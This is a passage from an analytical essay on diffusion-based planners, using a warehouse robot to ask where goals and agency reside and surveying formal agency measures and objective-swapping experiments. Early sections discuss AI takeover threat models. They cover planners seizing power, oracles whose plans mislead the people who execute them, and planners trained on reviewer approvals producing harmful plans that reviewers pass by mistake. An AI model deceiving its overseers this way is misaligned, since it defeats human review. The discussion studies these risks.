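These thought experiments concern systems far more capable than a delivery robot, and it isn't obvious how capable a system must be for them to apply. In a comment on the Wentworth dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. With "win a chess game against a grandmaster", every step of the argument has the same form, but the conclusion is false, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. With "take over the galaxy", Ngo was willing to concede the argument. Something about curing cancer must therefore make it dangerous in a way that winning at chess is not, but the dialogue doesn't identify what.

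Ngo added that evolution optimised people poorly for abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. He suggested that systems less agentic than people might also be better than them at curing cancer. He was asking about the first AI able to do a given task, because everyone in the discussion already agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous at any task.

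Other commenters tried to supply a threshold. One suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the outside world. Ngo asked why the threshold should be at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so its programmers can describe the whole search space and state the goal exactly. This criterion is more useful because engineers can apply it before they build anything. A warehouse planner meets it only in part, because its tables contain only positions, velocities and motor commands, while it acts on a floor where there are also people.

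Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, treats the matter as one of degree. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, he argued that a system that only states plans must be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe than one that also carries them out, because its plans must mislead the people who execute them. He saw a non-trivial chance that this margin would last until AI could help people prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that leaving execution to people is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world in human hands, and that the system makes no strategic difference if they are too weak for that. They disagree about whether plans can be very valuable while people are still able to check them, and neither offers a measurement that would settle it.

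Another comment on the Wentworth dialogue questions whether anyone could write a plan for a really hard task in advance. Surprises require new decisions, and a plan that covered them all would be enormous. With only two possible observations after each of 32 steps, it would need more than four billion branches. A practical plan would instead include running a reasoner in real time, or the oracle would have to receive observations as they arrive and return one action at a time. The second arrangement is a replanning loop, even if a person carries out the actions. The comment concedes that high-speed trial and error might cure cancer without either arrangement. But for tasks in which other people respond, such as driving, a system without the loop may lose most of its usefulness.

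### How much a narrow prior helps

Wentworth's argument concerns all the plans that would work, whereas a trajectory prior samples from a much smaller set. If the robot has five possible moves at each of 32 steps, there are about 2 × 10²² possible sequences. Many of them deliver the parcel, including some that push people out of the way, but the prior gives most of its probability to the very few that resemble the recordings. Its tables also have no entries for buying servers or recruiting accomplices, so the planner can't represent most of the plans that worry Wentworth.

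In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected danger to appear more slowly in designs like this, where a network memorises shallow patterns and a separate procedure does the searching, but he stressed that this was not a general formula for safety.

A delivery robot's narrow prior is almost enough to settle fears that the robot will seize power. It does much less to prevent ordinary accidents, because the recordings include trips through the work area, and the sampler can join two safe trips into a route that takes solvent to a heater.

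The protection also depends on asking the planner only for things that somebody has already demonstrated. Nobody has recorded a cure for cancer, so a prior that excludes every unfamiliar plan would exclude the cure too. Engineers who want more from the planner have to widen the prior, either by adding more varied recordings or by retraining it on guided samples, as AdaptDiffuser does. Wentworth's argument applies better as the prior widens. Ngo's question about the threshold then becomes the practical question of how much widening is safe, which probably depends on the task.

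Replanning weakens the protection in another way, because the prior makes each plan resemble the recordings but doesn't ensure that the robot's actual path does. At a fork between two aisles, the robot might sample a plan that goes left, take one step, sample a plan that goes right, step back, and continue like this for minutes. No recorded robot moved this way, even though each plan would look like a recorded trip.

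### Inspecting plans before execution

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives two reasons why having people read the plans and discard the bad ones may not work. Reviewers may not recognise a harmful plan, and they may have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Both problems show up in the four-route example. At α = 5, 88% of the sampled plans cross the work area. A reviewer who catches every crossing rejects between seven and eight plans for each one she approves, and 97% of the approved plans use the corridor. If she misses one bad plan in twenty, about 28% of the plans she approves cross the work area. At α = 1, with the same error rate, only 0.3% do. The protection a reviewer gives therefore depends heavily on how many bad plans the search produces.

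Trajectories are easier to inspect than a plan for curing cancer. A program can draw the route on a floor map and check its speed, its distance from the shelves and whether it enters a restricted area. It can't check anything the trajectory leaves out, such as where the staff are or whether the parcel contains solvent. The plan will also look fine even if the sampler has been too optimistic. A plan for the shortcut shows the door opening on time, so the reviewer needs a separate estimate of how often it does.

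Inspection works in Veedrac's story, where the user reads the script and does not run it. Veedrac acknowledges that inspection would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the script run. A planner could produce a milder version of this problem if engineers trained the objective on reviewers' approvals. Guided sampling would then favour plans that reviewers would approve, including harmful ones they would approve by mistake.

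Frequent replanning makes human review nearly useless. If a car replans twenty times a second, a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each plan would see one in 600. Her approval of an eight-second plan would cover only its first twentieth of a second, after which the car might follow a different plan. Engineers could make the car follow the approved plan to the end, but at 10 metres per second it would then travel 80 metres without responding to anything.

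Software can check plans at that speed, but approving each plan separately doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. Suppose a rule lets the warehouse robot stop in front of a fire exit for up to ten seconds, and each plan has it stand there for eight seconds and then leave. The robot carries out only the first step, which is to stand still, and then samples a similar plan. If this keeps happening, the robot can block the exit for an hour even though every plan passes the check. To catch this, the software would have to record how long the robot has already been there.

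## Formal tests of agency applied to the parts and the whole

At α = 1, the warehouse robot would make the same trips if an engineer used its guided probabilities as the prior and set its objective to zero. Many other divisions between prior and objective would also produce the same behavior, so no one could tell from even years of trip logs which one the planner uses.

### One robot, many divisions

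To make a new division, take any function g that gives each trajectory a finite number. Multiply the prior by exp(g) and rescale it, then subtract g/α from the objective:

p′(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(g(τ))

J′(τ) = J(τ) − g(τ)/α

Guided sampling with this pair aims at p′(τ)·exp(αJ′(τ)), which is proportional to p(τ)·exp(g(τ))·exp(αJ(τ) − g(τ)). The two copies of g cancel and leave p(τ)·exp(αJ(τ)), the same target as before. (Real samplers make errors that depend on the division, so two real planners would differ slightly.)

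In the four-route example at α = 1, setting g = −log p gives every route a prior probability of 0.25 and changes the objective to J + log p. Setting g = J makes the objective zero.

| Route | Original prior and score | Uniform prior and score | Prior with no objective | Guided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, −0.69 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Go to the charger | 0.30, 0 | 0.25, −1.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
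| Deliver by the corridor | 0.19, 1 | 0.25, −0.66 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Deliver through the work area | 0.01, 2 | 0.25, −2.61 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Auditors who read only the objective would disagree about what this robot is for, depending on which version they read. The original objective scores the work area highest. The objective paired with the uniform prior scores the work area lowest, because that objective includes log p, which reflects the operators' reluctance to go there. The remaining version has no objective.

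Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result while studying how a machine could learn what people want. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. An observer who has seen what a person does in every possible state can therefore still attribute any reward to that person by also attributing the right kind of irrationality.

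Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, whereas the recipe with g keeps the guided sampling rule and changes only the prior and the objective. The extreme cases are still very similar. Armstrong and Mindermann pair a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero, which resembles the robot with no objective. They also pair a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. In that pair, as with the uniform prior, the reward contains all the information about behaviour.

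Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't identify the true division. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that these degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Negating both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity doesn't separate a person's reward from its opposite either. Similarly, the robot makes the same trips if its objective file contains −J and its sampler subtracts the gradient. They also claim that the division most people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, but they support this with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. They conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

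### Changing one file at a time

People don't come with separate files for reward and planning, but a diffusion planner does, so an engineer can intervene on one part at a time. Changing the guidance strength is enough to tell the three versions of the robot apart. These are the chances that each takes the work-area route:

| Division | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, objective J | 1% | 5% | 88% |
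| Uniform prior, objective J + log p | 25% | 5% | 0.003% |
| Guided prior, no objective | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The robots match only at α = 1. This gives the objective-only view a strong reply, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what people can learn by watching behavior, and an engineer with access to the files can learn from more than behavior.

Interventions show what each file does, but not which of its contents are goals. In the robot with the uniform prior, log p is in the objective file and responds to α just as J does. If the goal is whatever the objective file contains, the operators' habits became the robot's goals when an engineer moved them, although the robot went on making the same trips. A defender of this view could reply that log p is a habit in the wrong file. That may be right, but it relies on knowing where log p came from, so the file boundary no longer settles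 what counts as a goal. In practice, engineers also move objectives across this boundary whenever they fine-tune them into a model's weights.

Locating agency in these planners requires a definition that doesn't depend on file names, and several papers offer one. None of the four main accounts discusses diffusion planners, so the conclusions about the warehouse robot are inferences from their definitions.

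### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It chooses left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and finds cheese on the right in nine trials out of ten. If experimenters move most of the cheese to the left and give the mouse enough trials to notice, it will start going left. To make this formal, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, meaning the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mouse's choice counts as a decision aimed at the cheese if three things hold:

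- The rule for choosing changes when the rule for where the cheese appears changes.
- It still changes when getting the cheese has no further effects, so the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.
- It stops changing if the choice no longer affects anything.

If the warehouse owner now bricks up the corridor, a frozen prior still gives the corridor a probability of 0.19, so the prior fails the test. J fails too, because it has no policy to adapt. The coupled system also fails, because it still plans a corridor delivery 37% of the time at α = 1. Replanning lets the robot respond to its actual position, but each new plan comes from the same outdated prior. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that policies learned by reinforcement learning usually stop being agents under their definition once training ends.

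The coupled system responds to a changed J, but the third condition shows that this is not the right kind of adaptation. Suppose someone disconnects the wheels, so that motor commands have no effect. An agent that chose commands for their consequences would have no reason to prefer one command to another. The planner would still switch commands when J switched from speed to the charger, because its prior still predicts that the commands move the robot. If this definition is applied strictly, neither the prior, nor J, nor the coupled system with frozen weights is an agent.

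If operators record new trips after the corridor closes and engineers retrain the prior on them, the robot stops planning to use the corridor, so the planner together with this process does adapt. Kenton and colleagues make the general point with a thermostat. An installed thermostat won't adjust if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. The thermostat and its creation process therefore form an agent together. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

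For the warehouse robot, that process includes the operators, who would look for another way to deliver if the corridor closed. If the system's boundary includes the operators, even an unguided prior is part of an adaptive system, but the goals that drive the adaptation are the operators' own. This gives little support to either view of the planner, because the operators are in neither file.

A separate dynamics model, such as the one in LeCun's design, would need less help, because a robot could update it from its own failed trips and then plan around the wall. As long as the updating continues, such a planner comes much closer to passing. Retraining a learned objective could also help. If engineers retrained only J, and it learned to score corridor trips at 0, the corridor's share would fall from 37% to 18% at α = 1, even with the old prior. In each case, the system adapts through whichever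 part keeps learning about the world.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables also matters, since they treat the labels "decision" and "utility" as meaningful only relative to the variables in a causal model. If that model covers the planner's internal draft instead of the warehouse, the effects of actions are whatever the prior predicts. Editing the prior so that commands have no predicted effect would then stop the planner from responding to a J that scores only positions. On this description, the coupled planner passes the test because it acts for the sake of predicted consequences, although the link between those predictions and real consequences is fixed.

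#### Parts with narrow aims

Kenton and colleagues say that goal-directed intelligence can come from components that are not agents, such as actors and learners in reinforcement learning. In their worked example, an actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the reward that follows. Yet the formal procedure identifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's rating, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its ratings, so neither has reward as its own utility.

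A modeller who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser model that treats the actor and critic as one agent, and that agent has an incentive to influence both the state of the world and the reward.

Diffuser's locomotion planner has much the same structure as the actor-critic example, with the return predictor as critic and the sampler as actor. An accurate return predictor and a sampler guided by it together produce a robot that pursues reward. This is good support for the whole-system view, although the actor and critic in the example keep learning, and Diffuser's components do not.

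The formal guarantees don't carry over directly either. The proof that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that every agent always chooses an action with the highest expected utility. But at α = 1, the guided robot goes to the charger, which earns it nothing, 22% of the time.

#### Softer and stricter versions

Miehling and colleagues turn Kenton and colleagues' idea into a matter of degree, which they call functional agency. It requires generating actions towards an objective, modelling how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. They say a self-driving car adapts to context because it adjusts its driving to current conditions. By that generous standard, a replanning robot with frozen weights would also have some functional agency. J alone has none because it generates no actions. The prior models outcomes and generates actions, but whether its actions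 are directed at an objective depends on how one treats the demonstrators' aims.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. A system's own activity must change its rule for processing information, so memory isn't enough if the rule stays fixed. A planner with frozen weights fails this condition however often it replans, while one that retrains on its own trips can meet it. The condition is only necessary, so a planner that meets it may still not be an agent. It also seems too strict for safety purposes, because a robot with fixed weights can still pursue the goal of making a delivery as it moves through a crowd.

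### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from behaviour instead. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as an agent when beliefs and goals explain it better than physics does. A device explanation states which output follows each input. An agent explanation states a goal and derives the outputs from it, allowing for some mistakes. The observer begins by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half, then updates with Bayes's rule:

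P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the observed behaviour, and M_device is the same for device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test strongly favoured the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the test favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The test also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the triangle was very unlikely to reach such a hard-to-reach place by chance.

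In the four-route example, the same formulas favor the device explanation even when the robot is guided. Suppose an observer logs 100 trips in roughly the expected proportions and considers four possible goals, one for each route. For the unguided robot, the odds favor the device explanation by about 1.7 million to 1. With α = 5, the robot takes the work area 88 times and the corridor 12 times, and the odds still favor the device explanation by about 1,200 to 1. The agent explanation predicts that mistakes will be spread evenly over the other three routes, but all 12 fell on the corridor. The device explanation can fit that pattern because it is a plain list of probabilities.

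This illustrates an objection from Kenton and colleagues: when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing what it does already takes very little, so a goal can't shorten the description. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock that happens to behave perfectly for an agent.

A goal can do more to simplify the description of full trajectories. A robot that drives to the delivery point from hundreds of different positions is easier to describe by its destination than by a long table of turns. This is true whether J steered the robot there or the prior reproduced an operator's trip. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. They say that AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go without searching ahead, strongly invites a description in terms of goals even though it only reacts to the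 board. By the same reasoning, Diffuser's unguided block-stacker would probably count as an agent with the goal of building towers.

An unguided robot that delivers one parcel and then heads for the charger might also look like an agent that keeps changing its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow for this with a version in which goals can switch. In one test, the triangle turned from one balloon to another. The agent explanation was far better than the device explanation when goals could switch, but far worse when the goal was fixed.

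This method therefore counts against the objective-only view if being an agent means behaving in ways that are best explained by goals. Defenders of that view can reply that the method detects goals somewhere in the behaviour's history without showing that they belong to the system being observed. This criticism is fair, and it applies to any test that uses only behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness

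MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility U than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, the assumed policy is

π_β(d) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d])

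where E[U | d] is the expected utility of option d, and β measures how consistently the system pursues U. The score uses the β that predicts best:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d)] + log n

The average is over the system's actual decisions, and the logarithms are natural. A score of 0 means U does not help predict the system. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

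The measure doesn't depend on the scale of U, so doubling every utility leaves it unchanged. It also gives the same score to a system that avoids U as to one that pursues it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention an optional fix, which makes the score negative when the system does worse than random. With that fix in the rows that have a fixed utility, the warehouse robot scores as follows:

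| Utility | Unguided | α = 1 | α = 5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery speed (J) | −0.26 | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Delivered or not | −0.19 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Best-fitting utility over routes | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 1.39 |

The strongly guided robot scores high on speed. The unguided robot scores below zero because the operators delivered in only a fifth of trips, while choosing among the four routes at random would deliver in half. At α = 1, J already affects the robot's choices, but the robot still delivers in less than half of its trips, so its score is slightly negative.

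The maximum for delivery is lower because two of the four routes lead to delivery, and doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 21.4.

The last row of the table allows any utility over the routes. For the unguided robot, the best-fitting utility is log p, the same term that the uniform-prior division added to the objective. The measure uses random choice as its baseline and attributes every departure from it to a goal, so habits count as goals. This baseline also makes the estimate for the strongly guided robot too low. The robot's guidance strength is 5, but the β that best fits its pursuit of speed is about 2.3, because part of the guidance goes into overcoming the prior.

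Replacing random choice with the prior as the starting point is a small change that would suit the objective-only view much better. The unguided robot would score exactly 0, the scores for speed would be 0.15 at α = 1 and 3.88 at α = 5, and the best-fitting β would equal α. MacDermott and colleagues don't propose this version, which assumes that nothing in the prior is a goal. Under it, Diffuser's unguided block-stacker would score 0 no matter how many towers it built. Choosing a starting point is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and in this case it decides most of the dispute.

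With either starting point, the measure doesn't score J by itself, because J makes no decisions and so has no policy to predict. In the table, the same J goes with scores of −0.06 and 1.00 when only α changes, so the score depends on how the parts run together. The original version also gives all three divisions of the robot the same score at α = 1, since they behave identically, so it can't locate the goal in a particular file.

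MacDermott and colleagues note other limits of their measure. An observer who measures the wrong variables can miss a goal entirely, and treating a system's own actions as its target can make almost any consistent behaviour look purposeful. The bottom row of the table comes close to that second mistake. The score also covers only the situations a system has met, and it may change when conditions change. They hope to apply the measure to a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour, which would be more useful for deciding whether a trajectory prior does some planning of its own.

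MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' test because its result depends on which variables a modeller labels as mechanisms. Modelling the same mouse with and without those labels gives different answers. But they concede that testing a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, may better separate real goals from accidental ones.

### Choosing a frame

These tests disagree about the same robot because they rest on different prior choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that such choices are unavoidable. It takes agency to require a boundary, actions that originate within it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to the goal, and argues that anyone applying this definition must separately commit to a way of judging each requirement. Together, these commitments form a reference frame.

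For a planner, the most obvious decision is where to draw the boundary, but someone also has to decide what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. The goal has to be specified because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description "wants the room at 20 degrees". A frozen planner adapts constantly in a frame that counts changes to its plan as the robot's position changes, but it never adapts in a frame that counts only changes to the function it applies.

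The two views of the planner can be read as frames. In the objective-only view, the boundary contains only J, and only a deliberately supplied score counts as a goal, but it is then hard to find any action inside the boundary. In the whole-system view, the boundary contains the running robot, so the action is easy to find, but whether the demonstrators' habits count as goals remains open. If the boundary also includes the people who retrain the robot, the system shows the strongest adaptation, but it is hardest to say whose goals it has.

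Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection goes too far, because speed also depends on a frame, and people can measure it and agree on the answer once they have chosen one. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves even the mathematical definition of an agent's frame to later work. The paper also has no settled principle for choosing among frames, so it explains why the two sides disagree but not which frame they should use.

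### Does coupling make the prior part of the agent?

One objection to the widest boundary is that connecting things does not make them one thing. In the philosophy of mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a notebook can become part of a person's memory if the person relies on it in the right way. Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that something is part of a system because it is coupled to that system. Nerve cells, for example, are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of them.

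A defender of the objective-only view could likewise argue that connecting a prior to an objective doesn't make the prior part of an agent, just as giving a driver a map doesn't make the map part of the driver. This is a good reply to anyone whose only argument for the whole-system view is that the components exchange signals at every step.

The comparison to a pencil or a map assumes that an agent already exists on one side of the connection. The mathematician could think before picking up the pencil, and the driver could walk home without the map. But J can't produce a route until it is joined to the prior and the sampler, so it is hard to say what agent would be using the prior as a tool.

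Adams and Aizawa's standard doesn't favour J either. They hold that what makes something part of a mind is its nature, and they propose that mental processes must involve content that, unlike a stop sign's, doesn't get its meaning from social convention. A hand-written J seems to get its meaning from convention, since "1 for a delivery" means a delivery only because the engineers chose it to. The prior's internal states came from training on recordings, so on some theories of meaning they might have the required kind of content. The standard concerns thinking, which agency in the working sense doesn't require, but if the objection is applied to agency anyway, it may exclude J before it excludes the prior.

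In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, published in the same volume as the essay by Adams and Aizawa, Clark replies that coupling was never meant to make a pencil think. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but it is still part of a system that does. Similarly, the whole-system view claims only that the prior is part of an agent, not that it becomes one.

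Coupling alone doesn't make something part of the agent, since the warehouse floor is coupled to the robot too and nobody would call it part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers's conditions for including a resource are that it is reliably available, easy to consult, and normally trusted without checking. Diffuser's prior meets them well, because the sampler consults it at every noise level and doesn't check its predictions against another source. The prior meets them less well in planners that draw many unguided samples and use a critic to reject most of them, because the critic checks what the prior proposes. The floor meets them poorly, because the robot moves over it but doesn't consult it. The conditions were written for human memory, so they are only a rough guide for a planner, but they give a reason to include the prior and leave out the floor.

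## Replacing the objective while keeping the trajectory prior

Whether or not the prior counts as part of the agent, an engineer can keep it fixed and give the planner a different objective. If J rewards reaching the charger, for example, the warehouse robot goes there instead of delivering, without any retraining. That case is easy because there are only four routes in the table, whereas a real planner has to construct the new behaviour from noise, using a sampler that only approximates its target.

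Diffuser's block and maze experiments provided early evidence that this can work. Janner and colleagues added two guidance terms to make the same trained model stack blocks in a specified order or rearrange them. One favoured plans that ended in the right arrangement, and the other kept the gripper in contact with a block during stacking movements. Diffuser had moderate success on both tasks, while both competing learners scored 0.0, even in versions trained to accept goals. Moving the maze goal in every episode did not hurt Diffuser's performance, probably because almost any destination was familiar from the recordings.

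### New tasks for a simulated walker

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits the trajectory prior into two diffusion models. One proposes action sequences like those in the recordings, and the other predicts the states that would follow. The planner samples many proposals, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes with J, executes the first action of the best proposal, and then plans again. Because J only ranks finished plans, it doesn't need to be differentiable.

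Zhou and colleagues trained these models on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. They then discarded the learned objective and wrote a new one that depends only on the walker's height h:

f(h) = 5 · exp(−(h − h*)² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.0005

Here h* is the target height in metres. The walker earns a reward of 5 for being exactly at that height and about 0.4 if it is 5 cm off. With a target of 0.9 m, it lunged forward and kept its head down. At 1.2 m it balanced, and at 1.4 m it jumped repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues report that these behaviours don't occur in the recordings, but they show only one episode for each height and give no success rates. Diffuser could optimise the same rewards about equally well.

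Splitting the prior made more difference when the walker's body changed. Zhou and colleagues simulated a defect by limiting the torque in a foot joint, and the planner's score fell from 76.2 to 22.7. They then recorded 100 episodes on the damaged walker and fine-tuned just the dynamics model. The score rose to 30.7, which recovered only about 15% of the loss. Diffuser has no separate dynamics model, so they fine-tuned all of it, and its score fell from 25.9 to 6.8. The new recordings came from a planner trained on lower-quality data, so Diffuser may have learned that planner's poor movements along with the new dynamics.

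Planning like this is slow, which gives engineers a reason to train a faster network to imitate the planner's actions. Zhou and colleagues did this with a small network, which averaged 65.1 against the planner's 66.0. The copy has no separate objective J to replace, so anyone who wants it to behave differently has to go back to the planner and train another copy.

### Objectives written after training

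Jeon and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for a standard guided sampler. In one, an agent in a maze has to pick up gold that lies off the shortest path before reaching its destination. Diffuser with ordinary gradient guidance averaged 6.8 on the single-task version and 8.8 on the multi-task one. Sampling many plans and keeping the best raised these scores to 21.1 and 44.9, and Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner reached 43.7 and 72.4.

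Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner first draws a varied batch of plans, using an extra term that pushes the plans apart. It then picks a random point in each plan, keeps everything before it, adds some noise to the rest and denoises it again under guidance from J. This helps when a mediocre solution is easier to find than a good one. Jeon and colleagues built a robot-arm task with this property, in which most other methods tended to pile all the blocks in the wrong place. Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner scored 66.8 on it, compared with 31.1 for Diffuser and 39.7 for AdaptDiffuser, which retrains the prior.

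The gold task also needed two objectives. The user wants the plan to touch the gold once, so the true score is minus the smallest distance between the plan and the gold. Jeon and colleagues used that score to choose among finished plans, but they steered the sampler with minus the sum of the distances to the gold over every step of the plan. The sum pulls the whole plan towards the gold, including the part that should be heading for the exit. An auditor would have to check both functions.

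Zheng and colleagues made similar changes to a driving planner. They hid the speed limits from the trained planner and added a guidance term for a target speed between 10 and 14 metres per second, which the car followed closely. In one scene, with only a collision term, the car left the road to avoid a vehicle coming up behind it. It stayed on the road when they also added a term for doing so.

In *GuidedWAM*, Su, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested this on three publicly released driving models that generate a plan and predict the future scene. They left the weights unchanged and steered sampling with a penalty for getting within half a metre of the road's edge. Scores rose by 1.8, 1.8 and 3.6 points on a hard benchmark where the other planners they list score between 25 and 47. This guidance increased sampling time by less than 10%. However, a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles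 did not reduce collisions. Correcting the finished plan scored one to three points higher than guiding the sampler, but made successive plans less consistent.

Some systems that look similar don't let a user replace the objective. *GuideFlow* (2025) describes a driving planner with an adjustable aggressiveness setting between 0 and 1. The network learned the setting's effect during training, from a score attached to each recorded trajectory. A user can change this setting but can't add a new one, such as for keeping away from cyclists, without retraining the network.

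### Steering physical robots

Many recent robot policies generate short sequences of actions instead of whole trajectories, but guidance works on them in much the same way. In *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025), the user specifies an objective with pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A separate dynamics model predicts how the scene will look after a proposed action sequence, and the gradient adjusts the actions to bring that prediction closer to the wanted pictures and further from the unwanted ones.

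In a simulated room with drawers, switches and buttons, this guidance method produced the target behaviour about 70% of the time, nearly nine times as often as the unguided policy. A policy trained to accept a picture of the goal succeeded almost every time, as long as the pictures resembled those in its training. When Du and Song used pictures with the robot and the other objects in random positions, that policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and guidance did 5.4 times better on average. Training for a goal in advance therefore seems to work best when engineers know what users will ask for, while an external objective works better for requests that nobody anticipated.

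Du and Song also steered a publicly available policy that puts cups on saucers. With guidance, the robot chose the cup of the requested colour in 72.5% of trials. They then steered it towards touching a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to do. Guidance doubled how often the robot touched the mouse, but it still touched the mug more often. The dynamics model's training data included people handling computer mice, so even this partial success relied on learned knowledge that the policy lacked.

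*VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) measured how far guidance can take a policy from its training data. The policy had learned from 28 demonstrations to put cables in a bag with a robot arm. The objective came from one successful run by the same policy. A vision-language model picked out the distances that mattered, such as the one between gripper and cable, and the objective penalised departures from how those distances had changed during that run.

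When the cable lay close to its training positions, the arm succeeded in 9 out of 9 trials with or without guidance. When the cable was somewhat further away, guidance raised the success rate from 29.6% to 63.0%. At the furthest positions, the arm failed in all 12 trials either way. Bucker and colleagues then put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one of them. The arm reached for the named object 54.2% of the time without guidance and 95.8% with it. But the guided arm got the object into the bag in only 62.5% of trials, up from 33.3%, because guidance directed the arm to the right object but didn't improve its grip.

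### Enough probability, and a score for noisy drafts

These results fit a simple calculation. Suppose the wanted behaviour has probability q under the prior, and J gives it 1 and everything else 0. Under exact guided sampling, its probability becomes

q·e^α / (q·e^α + 1 − q)

The table gives the guidance strength that raises this to 90%, and the number of unguided samples needed for a 90% chance that at least one shows the wanted behaviour.

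| Prior probability q | Guidance strength α | Unguided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 11.4 | about 23,000 |
| 0.000001 | 16.0 | about 2.3 million |

Guidance seems to need only a small increase in α to produce much rarer behaviour, because α grows with the logarithm of the rarity. This helps explain why Du and Song's guidance did better than choosing among samples when the behaviour was rare. After they removed 99% of the recordings of switching on a light from the policy's training data, guidance still produced that behaviour 40% of the time.

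But the formula assumes a perfect sampler. Du and Song explain that strong guidance can push a draft so far from the training data that the network predicts the noise wrongly, and the errors build up over later steps. Su and colleagues found that two of their driving models improved at guidance strengths from 0.01 to 0.10 and collapsed at 0.20, while the third worked best at around 4. Anyone who replaces the objective will usually have to find a new α as well. Bucker and colleagues avoided some of this tuning by searching for the best step size at each noise level and taking no step if none reduced the penalty. In simulation, guidance with a fixed step reached 23.8%, slightly worse than the 26.3% without guidance, and the full method reached 37.5%.

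Choosing among finished plans avoids pushing drafts away from the trajectories the model learned. *SWAP* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot that has to avoid collisions. It samples several plans from an unchanged diffusion model and keeps the one with the highest score. The last column of the table lists the drawback.

The new objective also has to give useful scores to drafts that are still mostly noise. One solution is to train on noisy examples, as Janner and colleagues did with their return predictor and Du and Song did with their dynamics model. For Janner and colleagues, a new reward requires a new return predictor, although the prior stays the same. Du and Song need only new pictures to change the objective, as long as their dynamics model covers the outcome.

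Zheng and colleagues and Su and colleagues instead estimate the finished plan from the current draft and score the estimate. In Diffuser's notation, the estimate is

τ̂⁰ = (τⁱ − √(1 − c(i)) · ε_θ(τⁱ, i)) / √c(i)

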